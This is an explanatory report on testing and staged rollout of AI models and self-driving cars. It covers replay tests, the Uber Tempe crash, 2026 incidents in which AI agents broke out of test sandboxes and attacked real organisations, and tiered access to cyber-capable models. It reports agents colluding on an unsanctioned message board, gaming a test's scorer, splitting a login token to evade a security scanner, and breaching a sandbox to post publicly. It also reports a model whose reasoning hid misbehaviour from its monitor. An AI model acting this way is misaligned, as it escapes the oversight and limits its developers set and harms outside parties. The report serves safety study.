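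The researchers also tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but they describe those experiments as preliminary. Faults that build slowly still deserve more attention. Answers that encouraged emotional reliance were three times as common as forecast. The test setup may partly explain the gap, but one would expect this fault to grow over a long exchange.

Future users may also want different things from past ones. A tax deadline, a war or a new feature can change what people ask about. Williams and colleagues found that fault rates typically varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI had also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks. They now think using only the most recent conversations would have worked better than sampling from a whole release period.

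A large jump in ability is harder to allow for. If a new model can run a small business's accounts for a month, no recording shows how people will ask for this, because they had no reason to ask the old model. The four models in the study were closely related and had similar abilities, and the researchers warn against assuming that the forecasts would hold after such a jump.

### A fault that occurs once in a million messages

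OpenAI says the rarest fault its published experiments could detect is one that occurs in about one in 200,000 messages. It sampled roughly that many conversations from each of the three older models. A fault that rare has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 replays.

Suppose a new model has a dangerous fault that occurs once in a million messages. If the service answers a billion messages a day, the fault will occur about 1,000 times a day after release to everyone. Yet there is about an 82% chance that it never appears in 200,000 replays. If it does appear, it will probably be in a single flagged answer, which engineers could dismiss as a mistake by the grader.

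OpenAI would have to replay 3 million messages to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. That is less than half a percent of one day's traffic, so OpenAI has more than enough conversations. The cost comes from generating and grading the answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 100,000 would produce 30 false alarms alongside about three real cases, but a person could read them all in an afternoon.

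A new kind of fault is harder to find than one already on the list. When Williams and colleagues calculated what their audit could rule out, they assumed it would reliably detect a new fault only if the fault appeared at least ten times in the sample. If a fault occurs once in a million messages, an audit would need about 16 million replays to have a 95% chance of capturing it at least ten times.

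The developer can reduce these numbers by choosing conversations where a fault is more likely. If the fault arises only when people ask about mixing medicines, and those questions make up 1% of messages, replaying only that 1% reveals it with a hundredth of the effort. The developer then multiplies the measured rate by 0.01 to get the rate for all messages. This works only if someone already suspects that medicines are the problem. The researchers recommend this kind of targeted sampling for future versions, but they still consider deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous answers necessary to find the rarest faults.

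A staged rollout could also reveal this fault. If 1% of users received the new model on the first day, it would answer 10 million messages and give about ten people a dangerous answer. The developer would learn of the fault only if those people complained or the grader examined those answers. Replaying millions more messages before release is expensive, but it doesn't expose users to the dangerous answers.

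### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and sends requests over a network, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. A replay test needs a response to each of these actions, but the recording contains responses only to what the old model did. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

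OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to imitate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model writes what the computer would have returned. Williams and colleagues gave it four aids:

- the recording of the original task, so that an identical command can get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator can run commands
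- a database of earlier commands and their responses
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. A judge, itself a version of GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated ending for the same task and had to pick the real one. The judge picked wrong 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

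A more perceptive judge might still find differences. In the later test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also served as the judge, it picked the simulation as the real one 42% of the time. The fault rates are better evidence than the judge's guesses. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates matched those in real use to roughly within the margin of error.

The simulation is weakest when the new coding agent does something the old one never tried, because the recording then gives little guidance. A recorded drive has the same limitation if the car being tested turns left where the driver went straight. A more persistent agent would also be most likely to cause new kinds of trouble in these cases.

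Even so, the method produced a useful warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation, the model more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when its own staff used the model. Some of the replayed tasks came from staff using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result was not purely a forecast from older data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that many of OpenAI's observations about the model's behaviour came from these simulations. The absolute rates of these actions were low, and OpenAI went ahead with a limited release.

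OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra, the next flagship model, received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags come from a monitor that judges the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

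Much of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests that examined its actions. For example, it never attacked a decoy that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 55% of attempts. But if models' reasoning becomes less informative with each release, replay tests will detect fewer faults even if the models have not improved. OpenAI cautions that tasks from its own employees are a poor guide to how the agent will behave for outside customers.

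### A version for outside researchers

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's recent conversations, so its researchers tested whether a public collection could substitute for them. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the fault rates with those in ChatGPT.

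With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would show more of a particular fault were correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to notice a drastic change but not to choose between two similar models. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as most outsiders would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1.

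These averages include some very large errors. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that errors were about 37 times larger for six faults involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished unfinished work. WildChat is of little use for predicting these faults. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

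Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat messages to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri stages elaborate scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, whereas WildChat is full of everyday questions. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failings such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

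The researchers also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with a second judge and got almost the same ranking, but that judge was OpenAI's o3, which might share the bias. A judge from a different company would have been a better check.

No outside group appears to have replicated the main study, and none could fully do so without access to private conversations. Anyone can run the WildChat version on a new model, but only the company that serves the model can check the forecast against real use. OpenAI has encouraged other developers to make that comparison for their own models. Until they do, the evidence that WildChat predicts real fault rates comes only from tests of OpenAI's models on conversations with older OpenAI models.

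## Tests that caused harm: Tempe in 2018 and AI agents in 2026

Shadow mode and replay tests put nobody at risk, because they only log the system's output. But a test in which the system can steer a car or send commands over the internet puts people at risk, just as a release does. In 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian. In 2026, AI agents in three organisations' security tests attacked companies and people who had not agreed to take part.

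### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for automated driving was on its second lap of a test route. An operator sat at the wheel, but the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, began to push a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the last seconds went as follows:

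1. About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
2. At 5.6 seconds, the software detected Herzberg. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path correctly.
3. At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It was too late to avoid the crash within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator instead.
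4. The operator looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

*Blind Spot* explains that the software lost track of Herzberg's movement because it restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her. The software alerted the operator only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car was roughly 105 metres away when its software first detected Herzberg. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 60 metres. Even if the car had started braking hard only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to take effect, it would have hit her at about 22 mph, with less than a third of the energy of the actual collision.

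Uber had removed two other protections. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched these off whenever its software was driving. Uber said the two systems were not compatible at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported.

Removing layers of protection can raise the risk much more than it seems. Suppose the Volvo's braking, the second operator and the first operator each miss one danger in ten, independently of one another. Together they would miss one in 1,000, so relying on the first operator alone would make a miss 100 times as likely.

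The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and not addressing automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB cited two other contributing factors: Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

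Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber also enabled the Volvo's emergency braking during tests, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Shadow mode could probably have exposed the original fault, because a log of someone crossing the road would show the software repeatedly reclassifying that person.

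### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's ExploitGym test measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran the test without the filters it puts on released models. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, which OpenAI intended to keep off the internet.

In July 2026, agents got past these controls and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They were looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's technical report adds that they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

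The agents were working on separate tasks and had no permission to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board. They found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI says this effort did not improve their scores, because its version of the program did not include the check they were trying to bypass.

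Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they worked longer.

OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
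- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it.

The company made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

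The early failures gave OpenAI a warning while the damage was still small, which is the main benefit of a staged rollout. But the people who handled the problem in July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

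In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told it in the prompt that this was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
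- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials stolen from one of them, at a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

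Anthropic at first regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because Claude often wrote in its reasoning that the internet was part of the simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it continued its attack in most reruns.

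While collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### The AI Security Institute's open test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

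In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 would not necessarily misbehave in a fifth of similar tests, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed.

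The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on the 28th, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

### The barriers that people relied on

Uber relied on an operator to watch the road, and Anthropic relied on its belief that a network connection was off. Both protections would have been easy to check. Uber could have watched a sample of its cabin recordings, and Anthropic or Irregular could have tried to open an outside web page from a test machine before starting the model.

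OpenAI's case is different because it says it had "tested and validated" its sandbox. But the agents combined previously unknown flaws. Checking that an ordinary program can't reach the internet shows little about whether the sandbox can contain an agent that spends days looking for a way out. To test the sandbox properly, OpenAI would have needed to attack it with agents at least as capable as the ones it was meant to contain. The company now plans to use its models to attack its barriers continuously.

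AISI had no barrier between the agents and the internet. It had not told the agents to avoid attacking real people, and relied largely on the models' training to prevent this. It says it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's incidents came from a problem with how the tests were supplied rather than from four separate model failures, since one partner built all four tests. A properly sealed network would have prevented the incidents. But Anthropic's reruns suggest that Mythos 5 would have been dangerous in other tests too, so sealing the network removes only one cause.

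These mistakes harmed outsiders. Herzberg died. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, and at least two of the organisations Claude attacked did not know about the attacks until Anthropic told them. The developers learned the most, while outsiders could learn only what investigators were able to see and publish.

The NTSB is an independent agency with a legal mandate to investigate crashes. By contrast, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI invited researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that the law should require investigations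 with the NTSB's level of access after serious incidents. Anthropic has since given METR broader access, for an initial eight weeks.

All three organisations stopped some of their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet during this kind of training. The dates and changes in the table come from the organisations themselves and, for Anthropic's pauses and restart, from Reuters and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

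| Organisation | Stopped | Changed | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym from 20 July, the main model involved by 25 July, and later some training of models intended for release | Stronger isolation, and automatic monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during tests with tools | Some research by late August |
| Anthropic | All cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Live monitors that can block actions, and requirements for outside test providers | Cybersecurity tests and most training by 31 August |
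| AISI | Related tests, and staff access to the most capable models, on 28 July | Internet access only when justified, live monitoring, and checks that tasks are solvable | No date in its incident report |

### Sealed or realistic tests

A fully sealed test protects outsiders, but it may underestimate what a model can do. AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. If a test without these tools makes a dangerous model look harmless, its developer may release it with too few safeguards, and outsiders could then be far more exposed than in any test.

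Sealing a test also makes it harder to judge how a model would behave outside it. After the incidents, Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The result can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet or wrongly concluded, as Mythos 5 did, that it was part of the exercise. Replaying real conversations makes a test look less artificial, but imitating everything an agent might find online is much harder.

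The argument for sealing tests is that people outside them can't agree to the risk, and evaluators can't know in advance how much damage an agent will do, since that is part of what they are testing. An open connection also doesn't make a test fully realistic. These tests ran without the safeguards that ordinary users' models have. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

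Removing the safeguards makes the test more like an attack by someone who has stolen a model or disabled its filters. But evaluators can measure most of the skills such an attacker would need, such as breaking into a server, by using copies of real software on a sealed network. This loses some realism, but it avoids putting other people's systems at risk.

Anthropic's simulation also weakens the claim that only an open test could have revealed the problem. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 behaved badly in most attempts. Like Cruise's engineers, who simulated the sequence of events that led to a crash only after it happened, Anthropic's researchers could have found much of the problem earlier if they had thought of the right scenario.

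The best compromise is probably to cut off internet access in any test that runs without safeguards. In tests of ordinary behaviour, developers could keep the safeguards on and limit access to a short list of websites, somewhat like a geofence. AISI is building tighter network controls of this kind. A live monitor could also block dangerous actions.

The monitor also needs testing. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But separate monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

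## Staged access to AI models

Developers have two reasons for giving a new AI model to a few people first. One is to learn about the model, as in any staged rollout. The other is to give defenders a head start. When a model is very good at finding security flaws in software, its developer can let software companies use it to fix their products before attackers have anything similar.

The two aims call for different early users. A developer that wants to learn how a model will behave in general use needs people who resemble the general public, including some who are careless or malicious, while one that wants to prepare defenders needs people it can trust. A hundred trusted security teams might fix thousands of flaws while revealing almost nothing about what a criminal would do with the model.

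### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake material in bulk. It therefore released the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with a version that had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

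OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. VentureBeat quotes the reasoning that findings from smaller models could inform decisions about larger ones. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

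OpenAI monitored how people used the released versions of GPT-2, and outside partners studied the models. By August it had found no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review, but it had seen people use GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar and answer medical questions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. They gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest, about twice that size, 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest version. It did so even though another group of partners had found that people could adapt GPT-2 for misuse by training it further on text of their choice.

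Private access for researchers was enough to produce the useful credibility result, because Cornell's survey included the largest model before its public release. The public stages mainly added evidence that no misuse had been seen. That evidence is weak because anyone could download GPT-2's weights (the file of learned parameters) and run the model on their own computer, where OpenAI couldn't see what they did. Some researchers also argued that others had already replicated the model, so holding it back no longer achieved much.

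### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented its new Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The company opened a preview to testers around the world. The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that by 15 February, a Reddit forum was full of accounts of the chatbot scolding users and denying obvious facts.

A user in India had described the same behaviour on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, 11 weeks before the launch. Willison (2023), a software developer, drew attention to the complaint, which was about a chatbot called "Sidney" that argued with users and told this one that their feedback was unwanted. The Irish Times' *Microsoft was tuning AI for months to fix disturbing responses* (2023) reports that when someone asked how to give feedback, the chatbot answered, "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior."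 Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, also describes users the chatbot had unsettled months before the launch.

Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that it had begun testing more than a year before with earlier models. It said the lessons from those tests had informed the new preview. The company had reportedly run some of the tests in India and Indonesia.

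The limited test revealed the fault, and a user reported it in public. It isn't clear whether the people who approved the launch knew about that report. The Irish Times reports that Microsoft had spent months trying to correct such responses, so at least some of its staff knew of the problem. They may have believed that a newer model had solved it. Microsoft could have checked this with little effort by having testers repeat the conversations from the forum with the new model.

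Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* reports that after launching the new Bing, Microsoft limited users to five chats per session and fifty per day because long conversations confused the chatbot. These limits worked somewhat like a geofence, and Microsoft could have launched with them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, and it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

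Before the release, OpenAI had scored the updated model's answers to prepared questions in offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of everyone else. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI says they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, a risk the company had been discussing for a while. OpenAI released the update because the measurements were favourable, and later said it should have paid more attention to the testers.

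Users soon complained that the model was obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

An A/B test is normally one of the best forms of staged rollout, because the early users are a small sample of the later ones. OpenAI's test failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. If 60% of users preferred the flattering version of an answer, OpenAI would count the fault as an improvement, and a larger or longer test would only make it more confident of the wrong conclusion.

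According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company learned of the model's sycophancy from a service that 500 million people used every week. A few people checking a thousand answers for flattery would probably have caught the fault earlier, and a replay test with a grader that looked for sycophancy might have too.

The developer also needs to repeat this work for every new version, because good behaviour in earlier versions is little reason to trust the next one. Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch.

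### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, access to it through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic had found that the model could discover flaws in every major browser and operating system, and argued that attackers would use this ability if the model were widely released, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reports.

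By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The main lesson of this first stage was about the defenders rather than the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, but now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though his short post gives no evidence for this. If he is right, attackers could already do much of what Anthropic was trying to delay.

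The later figures support his point about patches. By October, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws and Anthropic had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, enough for about 7% of the total. Even if every patch had fixed a high or critical flaw, 72% of those flaws would have remained open. At the same pace, closing them would take another 15 months.

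Those figures come from only 33 organisations, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. One patch can also fix several flaws. But finding more flaws doesn't help a defender who is already behind on patching, and a patch protects people only once they install it.

The length of the head start also varied, from nine weeks for the first partners to one week for those invited on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the June invitation, which went to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers, in more than 15 countries. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public.

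Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to preserve the defenders' head start. When a request touched on certain topics, a less capable model answered it instead. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. Glasswing members received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. From then on, their head start would shrink whenever someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

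Glasswing was less informative about the model's own misbehaviour. Anthropic discovered by searching its own test logs, not through a partner's report, that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity capability, Critical, before releasing it in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

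The release combined both kinds of staging. For ordinary work, OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for security professionals. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI admitted only a small group of testers and planned to expand defensive use later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

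OpenAI does not appear to have published what the first customers found. A gap of a few days is long enough to notice a frequent, obvious fault, like the false braking in version 10.3 of Tesla's beta, but not much else. Most of the public evidence about Astra's safety comes from tests OpenAI ran before the release.

In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test based on the July break-in at Hugging Face. The model is given a very hard task alongside services that are easy to attack but off limits. GPT-6 Cyber attacked these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it saw no such attacks by GPT-6 Cyber, but how reassuring this is depends on the number of runs. For example, after 4,000 runs without an attack,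 the true rate could still be as high as 0.075% by the rule of three, which is no better than the rate without the instructions.

That test measures whether the model stays within its assignment, not whether an approved customer might misuse it. OpenAI tries to prevent such misuse through vetting and monitoring.

### Access in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now sort users into tiers. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme to form the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's Daybreak has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for offensive testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

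| User | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5.2, with cyber and biology safeguards | Astra, with its strongest cyber functions held back |
| Vetted defenders | Defense Access: incident investigation, malware analysis | Daybreak Blue: Astra for defensive work, including some individual researchers |
| Teams that simulate attacks | Red Team Access: organisations only | Daybreak Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber, with GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first |
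| Groups protecting critical systems | Specialized Access: vetted with the US government | A separate group within Daybreak Red |

Anthropic's tiers also include Mythos models. The latest, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and is available only by application, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 30 November, Anthropic extended access to verified security teams in American government through a restricted Amazon cloud service, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber would reach every Daybreak Red customer within weeks. Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first.

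The tiers differ greatly in what they let users do. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyberattacks, with five attempts at each. With the public safeguards, the system blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, it blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, it blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

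A good record among public users is therefore weak evidence about what will happen under Red Team Access, because different safeguards determine what the same underlying model will do. A developer that moves people from one tier to the next has to start collecting evidence again, much as Waymo did when it removed the specialist from behind the wheel.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports some security researchers' complaint that the limits put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download, while a defender in Daybreak Blue still encounters refusals. The complaint has some merit, since a head start is useful only if defenders can do the work. But an attacker with an open-weight model has a weaker tool than Astra, so the complaint is a better reason to vet defenders faster than to remove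 the limits for everyone.

### Use inside the company

A developer's employees usually work with a model before any customer receives it. An agent used inside the company can harm outsiders, just as an agent under test can, yet companies often treat this internal use as preparation for the first stage.

In mid-2026, OpenAI employees began limited use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes two incidents that the company's earlier tests had not predicted.

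In the first case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better method. Its instructions were to post the results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest's rules asked entrants to submit theirs on GitHub, a public website for code. The sandbox blocked this, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub.

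In the second, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting a login token in its code. The model split the token in two and joined the pieces only when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the scanned code. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because each step can look harmless alone. When the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases. It then restored limited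 access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is a good example of learning from a small stage. The faults were new, employees' work exposed them, and OpenAI stopped before any customer had the model. Its account would be more convincing if it gave the number of incidents and the share that the monitor caught. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out.

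This stage also affected people outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Nobody objected to sharing a better training method, but if the submission had contained a stolen password, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It kept many internal Astra projects on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, so outside customers never used it.

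### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them, and applying the lessons to the next release. In 2025, it defended this approach by describing the path to human-level AI as a continuous evolution instead of a sudden leap. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from current models how to make later ones safe. The company attributed its caution with GPT-2 to its older view that progress would come in a sudden leap.

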